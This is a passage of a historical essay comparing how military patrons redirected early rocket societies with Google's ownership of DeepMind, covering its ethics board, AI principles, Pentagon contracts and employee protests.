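Near the end of the war the society had 237 paying members and one employee, a former secretary of Pendray's who came in two days a week. Its leaders then turned it into a technical society for the growing number of people who worked on rockets. New by-laws in 1947 created grades of membership and specialist subcommittees, including one on "aerodynamics and space problems". The journal, *Astronautics*, became the *Journal of the American Rocket Society* and later *Jet Propulsion*. The society hired James Harford as executive director in 1953, and he raised the number of corporate members from 10 to 61 in two years.

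According to AIAA, the society "largely ignored the issue of spaceflight for close to a decade" because of the war and the demands of early Cold War rocket work. Many members were doing that work. The summer issue of *Missile Away!* (1954), the magazine of the American Rocket Society's New Mexico and West Texas section, had an Army missile on its cover. It also carried a notice about a laboratory that worked for the White Sands range and was firing rockets there to put up targets for anti-aircraft missiles. The section had a missile range in its region, so it can't be taken as typical of the whole membership, but most paid rocket work in the United States in those years was for weapons.

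The society's goal therefore probably changed through its members' employers, though not in the way it changed at the Soviet institute. Nobody outside the society chose its leaders or told it what to publish. Engineers joined for help with their jobs, and as they came to outnumber the enthusiasts, the society began to serve those jobs. This goal displacement could happen without many members changing their minds, since most members in 1955 had never belonged to an interplanetary society.

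In 1950 the British society invited members of the American society to an international congress on astronautics. Those who accepted came home and revived their society's interest in spaceflight by setting up a committee on it. More conservative members objected, while others thought the society was still doing too little and broke away to form the American Astronautical Society.

The committee's main product, *On the Utility of an Artificial Unmanned Earth Satellite*, dated 24 November 1954, asked the National Science Foundation only to pay for a study. Time's *Unmanned Satellite* noted the cautious language and assured readers that the society was "made up of engineers, not space cadets", a reputation it had wanted since 1934.

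The American Rocket Society took up spaceflight with enthusiasm once the government was paying for it. More than 12,000 people came to its five-day Space Flight Report to the Nation in New York in 1961. Two years later it merged with the Institute of the Aerospace Sciences, a body for aircraft engineers that had been losing members as attention moved to space. Many members argued against the merger, but a large majority voted for it.

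### The law against rockets

Cleator, a young engineer from near Liverpool, founded the British society in October 1933 with about a dozen others, most of them science fiction readers. He wanted to experiment as soon as there was money. In 1936 a London member, Ralph Morris, began building a liquid-fuel rocket from a design they had worked out together, but the government forbade it. Cleator appealed to at least two members of Parliament. That August he received an official reply that experiments with liquid fuel would break the Explosives Act.

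The *Explosives Act 1875* listed rockets among explosives, which it licensed rather than banned. According to the text in the Irish Statute Book, people could make gunpowder only at a licensed factory, on pain of a fine of up to £100 a day, and a later section applied the same rules to other explosives. To get a licence, an applicant had to send the Secretary of State a scale plan of the site and then face a public hearing before the local authority, which a club that met in a café could hardly do. The Act did allow small quantities for chemical experiments, which probably covered the society's fuel tests but not a rocket meant to fly.

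The authorities enforced the law unevenly. In 1934 a German, Gerhard Zucker, fired mail rockets in Sussex in front of reporters. The inventor Harry Grindell-Matthews tested rockets on his estate in Wales, reportedly with £25,000 from the government for an anti-aircraft weapon. But the police took Eric Burgess and other teenagers of the Manchester Interplanetary Society to court after they fired six powder rockets in a public park in March 1937 and the last one exploded, injuring spectators. The magistrate let the teenagers off after they promised never to use potassium chlorate and sulphur again.

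Lack of money would have stopped the British society even without the law. Its research fund stood at £5, about half the cost of the first American rocket, and two of its fuel tests used up £2 10s. The government was no help. An Air Ministry official had told Cleator that the ministry did not think it would be "justified in spending any time or money" on the subject.

### A Moon ship on paper

The society moved to London in 1937, and its technical committee began designing a ship to take two or three people to the Moon and back. Clarke and the mathematician Maurice Hanson calculated the route. By the summer of 1939 the plans showed a vehicle 32 metres tall, weighing about 1,000 tonnes and made of 2,490 separate solid-fuel rockets in six tiers. The crew would discard the rockets as they burned out. Small units would be cheap to mass-produce, and firing them in groups would give some control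 over the thrust. The committee put the cost at £200,000 and compared it to the price of a destroyer.

Members built one instrument, the coelostat, which used two rotating mirrors and two fixed ones to hold the view of the stars still for navigation. The ship needed it because it was to spin so that the crew would feel some weight, and the spin would make the stars appear to move past the windows. Members also took five alarm clocks apart to try to make an altimeter.

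The committee chose solid fuel partly because it thought the pumps for a large liquid-fuel rocket would be too difficult. Engineers at Peenemünde were then secretly perfecting such pumps, and the rockets that took people to the Moon thirty years later burned liquid fuel. The society's independence therefore left it without knowledge as well as hardware. Through the study, though, members kept working on the founding goal, which hardly anybody in the better-funded groups was doing in 1939.

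### Cleaver and Clarke against military rockets

The society closed for the war, then grew from 250 members in 1946 to 2,500 in 1953. The V-2 attacks on London had shown the damage a large rocket could do. In a magazine in February 1945, Clarke proposed using V-2s to study the upper atmosphere, and a year later he argued that the United Nations Security Council should control all nuclear weapons. *The Province of All Mankind* covers his October 1946 address to the society, "The Challenge of the Spaceship", in which he attacked an American who wanted the Moon as a possession of the United States. Clarke said that if nations meant to carry their empires into space, enthusiasts had a "duty" to "hamper and delay" space travel, whatever their own hopes.

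Arthur "Val" Cleaver, an engineer at the aircraft-engine maker de Havilland, addressed the society a year later. He conceded that humanity's only interplanetary voyages so far "have been flights of fancy" (quoted in Geppert's *Flights of Fancy*), and thought that only a federation of states or a world government could afford real ones. He proposed an Interplanetary Authority, modelled on the United Nations, to govern space technology for everyone's benefit, and hoped that exploration would give people an outlet for the energies that went into war. In effect, he accepted that spaceflight needed a rich patron and wanted that patron to be all nations together. Until such an authority existed, he wanted enthusiasts to resist military use and "save all that we can for the cause of enlightenment".

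In practice, Cleaver's position allowed an engineer to take military money and get some science out of it, as Malina did with the WAC Corporal. Clarke, by contrast, was prepared to give up the founding goal, at least for a time, if the wrong people were pursuing it. No other rocket group had proposed so strict a rule. It was never tested, because the society had no rockets to withhold and nobody was asking it for any.

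British enthusiasts had not always kept away from weapons either. During the war, Burgess offered the government an anti-aircraft rocket, which it turned down. Cleator told Pendray in September 1939 that he had given up trying to interest the authorities, and that he hated to think of the rocket "turned to destructive purposes". He might well have refused a military contract if the government had offered him one.

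### What independence cost, and what it achieved

The British society had less money than the American one and built less, but it kept its stated purpose more fully. Having little money was not enough to protect a society's goal, however. The Cleveland Rocket Society, founded in 1933, also had no military patron. It tested engines on a rich member's estate and paid for its last engines by selling stamp collectors envelopes marked "First Flight", though it never flew a rocket. By the summer of 1937 it had run out of money and members. The British society lasted because its main work, writing and designing, cost very little. If its members had insisted on building rockets, it would probably have needed a patron or failed as the Cleveland society did.

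It is harder to show whether ideas alone, without hardware, influenced later space policy. The British Interplanetary Society's *History of the BIS* lists Clarke's 1945 proposal for communications satellites, which he first circulated privately among members, and the society's part in founding the International Astronautical Federation. The society has an interest in claiming credit, and having an idea first does not prove that later engineers got it from the society. *The Province of All Mankind* finds that Clarke's technical proposals had little support outside British engineering circles at the time, although his fiction anticipated the language of the 1960s space treaties.

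The British invitation of 1950 led to the American society's space flight committee, whose satellite proposal is the best case for real influence by either society. The proposal may have helped persuade President Eisenhower to launch a satellite, but others were already pressing for one. The international committee planning the Geophysical Year had recommended satellites in October 1954, a month before the proposal. The Air Force had also won permission that year to start work on a reconnaissance satellite, according to AFSC, the Air Force Systems Command. AIAA counts the proposal among the most persuasive documents behind Eisenhower's decision, but these dates make that doubtful.

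The British society had changed few influential people's minds about space travel at home. Watson's *Reaching for the Stars* quotes the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, who in 1956 called space travel "utter bilge" and doubted that anybody would ever put up enough money for it.

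## Whether the armies used the space enthusiasts or were used by them

Korolev and von Braun both joined amateur groups that hoped to reach space, then spent most of 25 years building weapons. Rockets that their teams had developed for armies launched the first Soviet and the first American satellite within four months of each other. Historians still disagree about which side benefited more from the arrangement.

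### The case for a detour

The sociologist William Bainbridge thinks the enthusiasts did. He made the case in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), which began as his Harvard dissertation. Bainbridge (2002), in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*, restates it in steps:

1. Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth developed the idea of spaceflight without much influence on one another.
2. Their readers made contact and founded societies. This turned a scattered enthusiasm into a social movement, whose goal of travelling to other planets had no buyer among companies, armies or scientific institutions.
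3. "Shrewd and dynamic entrepreneurs", chiefly von Braun and Korolev, won government support by offering rockets as weapons. This was the military detour.
4. The movement became an institution in the form of the national space programmes.

If this is right, spaceflight came decades before ordinary customers would have paid for it. Progress should also slow once officials replace enthusiasts, and stop roughly where the practical uses stop. Bainbridge sees this pattern in the years after the Moon landings. Satellites near the Earth justified their cost by carrying telephone calls and monitoring the weather, but when he wrote in 2002, nobody had gone beyond low orbit for thirty years. In American surveys, the share of people who wanted to spend more on space rose only from 7.8 per cent in 1973 to 10.8 per cent in 1998.

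The slowdown fits his thesis, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that two rival governments paid for a race to the Moon and lost interest once one of them had won. A better test is whether armies without enthusiasts would have built large liquid-fuel rockets at all.

### Who wrote the story down

Neufeld's main complaint about *The Spaceflight Revolution* is that Bainbridge relied on earlier books and did "not one scrap of archival research". This matters because the rocket engineers and their friends had written many of those books. In *Creating a Memory of the German Rocket Program for the Cold War*, a 2008 chapter in a NASA volume, Neufeld traces the usual account back to Ley, Dornberger and von Braun, who all had good reasons to present Peenemünde as a step toward space.

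Very little of what von Braun said about his motives dates from the time. The best wartime evidence is his arrest in 1944, after he and two colleagues said while drunk that they would rather go into space than build weapons. The historian Walter McDougall, one of the critics Bainbridge was answering, takes the arrest as a sign that the rocket team had a "hidden agenda" of spaceflight. The remark is fairly good evidence because the men had nothing to gain by it, but it covers only three members of the team.

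The other statements come from after the war. After von Braun visited him in New York in December 1946, Ley wrote to a friend that he had found neither an outspoken anti-Nazi nor a Nazi, only a man who wanted to build rockets. In 1950 von Braun wrote a memoir for a British Interplanetary Society book that never appeared. In it he wrote that during the 1932 talks with the Army his group had felt no moral scruples about how others might use its work, and had wondered only "how the golden cow could be milked most successfully". The New Yorker printed the remark in 1951, but it was missing from the version of the memoir that the society's journal published in 1956.

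By then von Braun had a different audience. A ghostwritten 1952 article, "Why I Chose America", presented his surrender to the Americans as a choice between East and West, but he had been under the control of an SS general who happened to order him in the direction he wanted to go. He also gave the U.S. Army the wrong date for joining the Nazi Party, saying in 1947 that he had joined in 1939 rather than 1937, and he did not correct a biographer who wrote 1942.

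The 1950 passage is the most believable of these statements, because it does him little credit and somebody later took it out. An essay from the Library of Social Science (2017) quotes it as proof that he dealt with the Nazis and the Americans in the same "transactional" way. But in the passage he also claims that his group cared only about space, which is just what a British spaceflight society would have liked to hear. He was also recalling talks from 18 years earlier.

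Neufeld also points out that most of the 120 or so Germans who worked with von Braun in America had joined the programme under the Nazis and had no earlier connection with rockets or spaceflight. Peenemünde was therefore not a space society working for the army, though after Sputnik journalists attributed von Braun's boyhood dreams to the whole team. Neufeld's point weakens this popular story more than it weakens Bainbridge's argument, because Bainbridge's third step requires only a few leaders who wanted to reach space and could influence what the engineers built. Bainbridge replies that his critics concentrate on later phases, and grants that there is "room to debate" how long the movement mattered.

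### What the armies wanted without them

Becker was looking into liquid-fuel rockets well before he hired anyone from the VfR, and the German Army did not need von Braun to tell it that such a weapon might be useful. But Becker's interest owed something to Oberth's and Goddard's writings and to Valier's rocket cars, so the Army got the idea partly from the movement, without paying for it.

Without von Braun, who opposed mass-producing an enlarged Borkum rocket, the Army would probably have built something smaller. The Soviet institute RNII is a rough comparison, because solid-fuel specialists dominated it and the Soviet Union fell behind Germany in liquid-fuel rockets. This is the best evidence in the military record for Bainbridge's view, but it can't settle the question because RNII is only one institute and the secret police had purged it.

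Siddiqi shows that a real Soviet movement began without the state. In Moscow in 1927, the Association of Inventors, a group of students, workers and unemployed people, held the world's first exhibition about space travel, with separate displays for Tsiolkovsky, Tsander, Goddard and Oberth. Goddard had written to the Moscow society in August 1924 to say he would be interested in working with it, and Tsander read the letter aloud to a rapt audience. This supports Bainbridge's first two steps, except that the pioneers and their followers were in closer contact than the story of lone geniuses suggests.

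But Siddiqi also dates the end of the public craze, in both Germany and the Soviet Union, to the mid-1930s. By the time the armies were spending heavily, little of the movement was left to influence them. A few engineers inside military organisations still had the original goal of spaceflight, and what happened to that goal depended on their rank and luck.

Korolev had more of both than von Braun in the 1950s. The Space Review credits him with winning over his superiors partly by hinting that the Americans were about to launch a satellite, which he seems to have believed himself. It also notes that von Braun had far less access to decision-makers. Korolev influenced what the R-7 carried, but the state had already decided to build it as a missile.

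### The same quarrel over physics and the oceans

Historians of science have had a similar debate about military money in American universities. Paul Forman (1987), in *Behind quantum electronics*, argued that physicists who thought they were using the armed forces had let military needs redirect their field from within. They came to find devices and techniques interesting because those were what their sponsors could use, so nobody had to order them to change subject.

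In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the historian of physics David Kaiser (2020) went through Forman's most striking evidence, which is about money. American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, supplied 96 per cent of this funding in 1949. They supplied 98 per cent in 1954, even though the government had set up the civilian National Science Foundation in between.

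Daniel Kevles argues in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished under military patronage and became more varied. Particle physics grew along with microelectronics, which had much more obvious military uses. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) supports this with evidence from the papers of physicists in quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, who worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time.

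Forman's percentages show that the armed forces could have steered physics, but not how far they did. Individual physicists kept their own interests, as their papers show, but we can't learn from those papers which subjects nobody took up for lack of a sponsor.

In *Science on a Mission*, Naomi Oreskes (2020) looks for such gaps in oceanography, where the U.S. Navy was the main patron. One of her examples is a 1965 proposal to study giant squid from the Navy-funded submersible *Alvin* (retold in Science News, *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*). Sea life was not a Navy priority, and the search got no Navy money. In their review of the book, Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that neglecting marine biology also discouraged research into the harm that Navy technology did to animals.

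Oreskes argues that secrecy also delayed plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, because data about the sea floor were classified. Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades* notes that the usual view is that Navy expeditions laid the theory's foundations. Both may be true, since the Navy could pay for the measurements and then keep most scientists from seeing them.

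Oreskes's finding about memory is the most useful for the rocket cases. Oceanographers liked to say they had "painted their projects blue", meaning they had invented a military purpose to get Navy money. She thinks they more often left a real military purpose out of their later accounts. Neufeld found much the same in the memoirs from Peenemünde.

Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who later funded research at the Office of Naval Research, rejects most of this. In the early 1970s he and his colleagues sent the office proposals, got the money, and only later came across a document describing the "military relevance" of their work, which officials there had made up. He also says the scientists who led a famous protest against Navy influence were never told what to work on.

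His story is good evidence that some projects were painted blue, here by the patron's own staff, but it does not answer the point about the squid. Briscoe accepts that the Navy chose broad fields, such as physical oceanography and geophysics, and says that every funder has to choose. But a patron that chooses the fields can change a science without changing any scientist's mind. Armies likewise paid for engines, guidance and fuels that soldiers could store, while the penniless British society was designing a cabin for a crew in 1939.

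### Spaceflight without the armies, or without the enthusiasts

A satellite in low orbit travels at nearly 8 kilometres per second. Ignoring the air, a missile needs a little over a fifth of that speed to hit a target 300 kilometres away, but about nine-tenths of it to reach one 10,000 kilometres away. A government that builds an intercontinental missile has therefore done most of the engineering needed to launch a satellite, whether or not anyone in the programme is interested in space travel.

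American history suggests that the wish for a long-range missile mattered more than the space enthusiasts did. *The Bomb and America's Missile Age*, by Foust, reviews a history by Christopher Gainor that shows how slowly the United States moved after 1945. The country had captured V-2s and von Braun's team, but budget cuts and quarrels between the armed services held back long-range missiles. Gainor (2014), in *Embattled Heavens ICBMs and Beginnings*, concludes that the United States would have had little of a space programme in the 1960s if the Air Force had not gone ahead with the Atlas missile in 1954. Explorer 1 was launched without Atlas, so his claim applies to what came after the first satellites.

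Without the enthusiasts, satellites would probably still have followed the intercontinental missile. The missile itself might have come later, because it was the V-2 that had shown both superpowers that large liquid-fuel rockets worked. A delay of some years seems likely, but nobody can reliably estimate how long.

Without the armies, the delay would have been much longer. Guggenheim's $100,000 for Goddard was an exceptional sum from a private donor, and the U.S. Army had authorised 36 times as much for JPL by mid-1946. Communications satellites would eventually have attracted commercial customers, but somebody would first have had to pay for a rocket to launch them. Spaceflight might have begun decades later, with telephone relays, and it is hard to see who would have paid to send people to the Moon.

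The bargain therefore favored the armies, which decided how large the rockets would be and when they had to be ready. The enthusiasts did use the armies for their own goals, but mainly when this required little from the armies, as with the WAC Corporal and Sputnik.

### Whether the goal was reached, and who paid

In 1969 people walked on the Moon, and von Braun's team had led the development of the rocket that took them there. This met the VfR's goal of building large spacecraft, though the society had been gone for 35 years. The larger hope of settling other planets has not been met, which is why Bainbridge wants a second spaceflight movement.

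The space enthusiasts reached their goal, but early accounts left out the worst harm done along the way, the suffering and deaths of the camp prisoners forced to build the V-2. American newspapers reported on the dead at Nordhausen in April 1945, but within a year or two the public had almost forgotten their connection with the V-2. Dornberger's 1952 memoir barely mentioned the underground factory and said nothing about camp prisoners. A 1963 East German book exposed von Braun's SS rank and his links to the camp, and it sold widely in the Eastern bloc but had almost no effect in the West. According to Neufeld, the old version became indefensible only after October 1984, when the U.S. Justice Department announced that Arthur Rudolph had given up his citizenship and left the country to avoid a trial over his part in managing slave labour.

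Bainbridge published his book eight years before that, when few English-language readers knew about the prisoners. But his 2002 essay, which cites Neufeld's research, still does not mention the prisoners. The word "detour" makes the omission easier, because it suggests that the only loss was time.

Most of the prisoners who died making the V-2 died because Germany wanted missiles to bombard London and Antwerp, not because spaceflight required mass production. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, eight months before the first camp prisoners arrived at Peenemünde, and later space rockets drew on what the engineers learned from designing and testing it. Mass production supplied the captured missiles that American scientists fired into the upper atmosphere, but the scientists needed only dozens of the thousands the factory built.

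The engineers' admirers sometimes make two conflicting claims. They credit von Braun's circle with bringing spaceflight forward, but also say that the regime would have built the missile and used prisoners whatever the engineers did. If the V-2 depended on the engineers, they share responsibility for the factory as well as credit for the satellites. If the regime would have built it without them, they lose much of the credit, and von Braun still went to Buchenwald to choose prisoners.

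## DeepMind under Google

Google bought all of DeepMind in January 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports. The armies had hired rocket engineers, funded them or merged their groups by decree, but had never bought a rocket society. Owning DeepMind gave Google the legal power to decide what the lab worked on, what it published and who ran it. DeepMind's founders understood this and asked for limits before they sold.

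### A slogan and an unpublished contract

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had earlier designed computer games, started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The second step is the public-spirited part, but it rules out very little, whereas the VfR's statutes named a spacecraft. DeepMind's website made more modest claims at the time of the sale. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* quotes the site as offering "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and lists simulations, online shopping and games as the first commercial uses.

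The conditions of the sale are better evidence of what the founders wanted to prevent. The two that have become public are an ethics and safety board to keep Google from abusing the technology and a ban on military use. Neither company has published the contract, so the evidence for these conditions is indirect.

The public learned of the board from a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed. The evidence for the military ban is weaker. An interviewer once told Hassabis that he had signed a contract with Google containing such a ban, and Hassabis answered without disputing it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned, quotes the exchange. Hassabis would know, so the ban was very probably real. But outsiders don't know how it was worded, how long it was meant to last or what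 would happen if Google broke it.

The founders had some reason to worry. Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013, and one of them, Boston Dynamics, held contracts with the American military. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked whether the DeepMind purchase was related to these acquisitions, but conceded that Google might just as well have wanted to improve its search engine.

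### The board, the talks and the merger

DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog's copy of a Guardian article, reports that the newspaper asked both companies several times and got only one on-the-record answer. Later accounts, based on interviews, describe one meeting in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk helped found OpenAI at the end of that year as a counterweight to Google. No decision by the board has become public. The board was hidden from public view, whereas Selznick's formal co-optation would predict a visible board with little power. Outsiders cannot tell whether it ever objected to anything.

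The founders then sought something stronger, a separate legal structure similar to a non-profit's with a partly independent board, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google ended the talks in 2021, after years of negotiation. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of her story, points to a weakness in DeepMind's position, its dependence on Google to cover its large losses. The founders could have left, but they would have had to leave behind the code, the computers and most of their colleagues.

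In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind. Its main job was to build Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Until the merger, DeepMind had chosen many of its own research problems, and Google had mostly just funded it. By the definition used for the rocket groups, the takeover was complete by the time of the merger at the latest.

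The merger probably also ended the military ban, whatever its wording. The ban covered DeepMind's technology, but both groups built Gemini and Google's cloud business sold it, so DeepMind no longer had a separate technology to withhold.

### Project Maven and the rule on weapons

The next rule about weapons came from protests by Google's staff, not from the sale contract. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. When employees learned that Google was working on it, thousands signed a letter demanding that the company stop, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and within days it published its AI Principles.

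The principles' section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. It allowed other military work. That year Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Turner attributes the decision to the principles, though Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

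The same summer, DeepMind signed a public pledge in its own name, as did Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

The Maven protest was still affecting Google in March 2026, when The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract eight years earlier. No other check in DeepMind's history had done as much. But the AI principles Google adopted after the protest were company policy with no outside enforcer, so Google could rewrite them.

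On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced a revision of Google's AI principles that removed the section on applications the company would not pursue. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI in a more complicated world, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together.

Hassabis defended the change in the interview that Turner quotes, saying that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He also said that working with governments opened the way to regulated industries such as banking and health care. He insisted that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

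He is partly right, since the 2018 text did contain that test, but it also banned weapons and surveillance regardless of the test's result. Turner objects that a person commits to a principle in advance so as not to be talked out of it later. The new wording no longer rules out weapons. Google reinterpreted its commitment and then denied having done so.

One argument for the reinterpretation is that if democracies need AI to defend themselves, a company that refuses all such work may do harm. Turner replies that a company can accept this and still sell AI to the military for some uses but not others. That seems correct, and Google's stated reasons don't answer it, because they support working with governments, which the 2018 principles already allowed.

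Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, guessed without inside information that the company feared bad treatment from the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons. The revision came two weeks after the inauguration, which fits Hinton's guess, but it also came during wars in Europe and the Middle East that had begun earlier, which fits Hassabis's explanation.

### "Any lawful government purpose"

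The first large contract came five months later, in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google also agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, brief it on how adversaries use AI, and run seminars on responsible use. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions. In September 2025 Google also won a $48 million cloud contract from the Defense Logistics Agency, according to The American Conservative.

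Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Gemini was available on the military's unclassified systems by February 2026. A Pentagon memorandum of 9 January had given every AI contractor 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of its models, and Anthropic was in open dispute with the department over the limits it wanted to keep. Turner says that senior managers at Google assured him the company would never sign such terms.

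On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified work. They wrote that otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Google signed a deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

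The contract is not public. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) passes on one source's account that it allows "any lawful government purpose". Turner quotes further terms from the press:

- The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".
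- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The leak is probably accurate. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, Google said it had amended its existing contract, and its public statement repeats the phrase about appropriate human oversight almost word for word.

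Turner complained at the time that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If the leaked terms are complete, the complaint seems right, because a clause about what the military should not do gives Google very little to enforce when another clause denies it a veto. That leaves the law and the Pentagon's own rules to restrain the military. The Intercept found no section on oversight in the Google papers it obtained, but it was still waiting for the papers on classified use, so the absence is weak evidence about the April deal.

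Google's managers told staff that the company was only providing API access, where the customer sends questions to a model and gets answers back. They called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security". With an ordinary customer, Google could look at the requests and stop abuse. Turner guesses that the military runs Gemini on servers inside a sealed network, where Google sees nothing. He cites no document, but he is probably right, because classified networks have to be cut off from commercial ones.

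Google could still refuse some military work. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. According to records seen by Bloomberg, the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, but Google told the government that it lacked the resources. So the review could stop a project that was plainly a weapon. Under the April contract, however, the Pentagon decides on the uses later and need not tell Google about them, so a review has nothing to examine.

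### Letters, resignations and a union

Turner was among the staff who tried to influence the decision. He concentrated on Dean because he thought Google would tolerate the resignation of a hundred ordinary engineers but not the loss of one or two people it could hardly replace. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and The New York Times reported that the Google signatures made officials warier of the company.

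Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms. They required human control over each use of force, barred the use of AI to profile people who were not already under investigation, and set up a seven-person review body under the chief scientist. A yearly report to all AI staff would include any case in which Google's leaders overruled the body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never gave him a verdict, and that Google never announced the April deal internally.

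He has a grievance, and he warns readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations. Dean or Hassabis may also have argued against the deal where he could not see it. But other people reported the dates and the contract terms, and no public sign of such an argument has appeared.

No one of Dean's standing left. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to the Pentagon deal and to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. In her resignation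 letter, she described a "fantasy world" in which AI cuts waste and protects ecosystems, and said she was not working in that world. The BBC found several others who had left or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Protest succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026, most likely because refusing had become much riskier for Google. Maven was a small contract that Google could give up without punishment. By April 2026 the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers for insisting on limits, and OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply classified networks. The Pentagon named eight companies on 1 May (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026), so the military would have had plenty of other suppliers if Google had refused.

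Staff in London have since turned to a union. A new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and in November Google agreed to let the union Prospect recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). About 1,200 DeepMind employees are due to vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, above all technology for automated killing (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). Steinhorn describes management's resistance so far as timid. Google could not quietly rewrite a union agreement the way it rewrote the principles, because the union would also be a party to it. But the agreement would protect the people who refuse without stopping the work, which Google could give to someone in California. Similarly, when the German society turned down secret money in 1934,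 its refusal did not stop the Army's rocket work, because von Braun was already working for the Army.

In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that some employees also object to legally binding confidentiality rules that keep them from warning the public about AI. These rules matter a good deal in DeepMind's case because the ethics board of 2014, the failed talks of 2021 and the contract terms of 2026 all became known through leaks or insiders.

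### What Google's money paid for

The best argument for the sale is AlphaFold. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and working out a single shape in a laboratory can take years. DeepMind's program learned from shapes that were already known, and in a 2020 contest it predicted many new ones about as accurately as experiments. DeepMind published the method and the code, then put predictions for about 200 million proteins online for anyone to use. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The introduction to a dialogue between Manyika and Hassabis (2026) calls AlphaFold the "first proof point" of his vision of AI for science, and it is the closest anyone has come to achieving the second half of the founding slogan.

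Google's computers may not have been essential. By DeepMind's account, the final version of AlphaFold 2 trained for about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, an amount of computing power that a rich university could have matched. A group at the University of Washington built a nearly as accurate program in 2021 with far less equipment, though only after DeepMind had described its approach. Google's larger contribution was probably paying a big team for years while it tried things that did not work. Few other patrons would have done that for a problem with no obvious use in advertising or search.

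AlphaFold also required little strategic sacrifice from Google, much as the WAC Corporal required little from the Army. DeepMind has become less open as the commercial stakes have grown. When AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, DeepMind withheld the code for six months, then released it for non-commercial use only. By then Hassabis was also running Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses the technology to design drugs.

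Hassabis no longer thinks that formal safeguards were the right thing to ask for. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind that Turner quotes at length, Hassabis says that a board set up to oversee the lab would probably have failed "when it came to the crunch", and that a charter written years in advance will set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn Google's trust and take part in the discussion when a safety question came up, a change he calls growing up.

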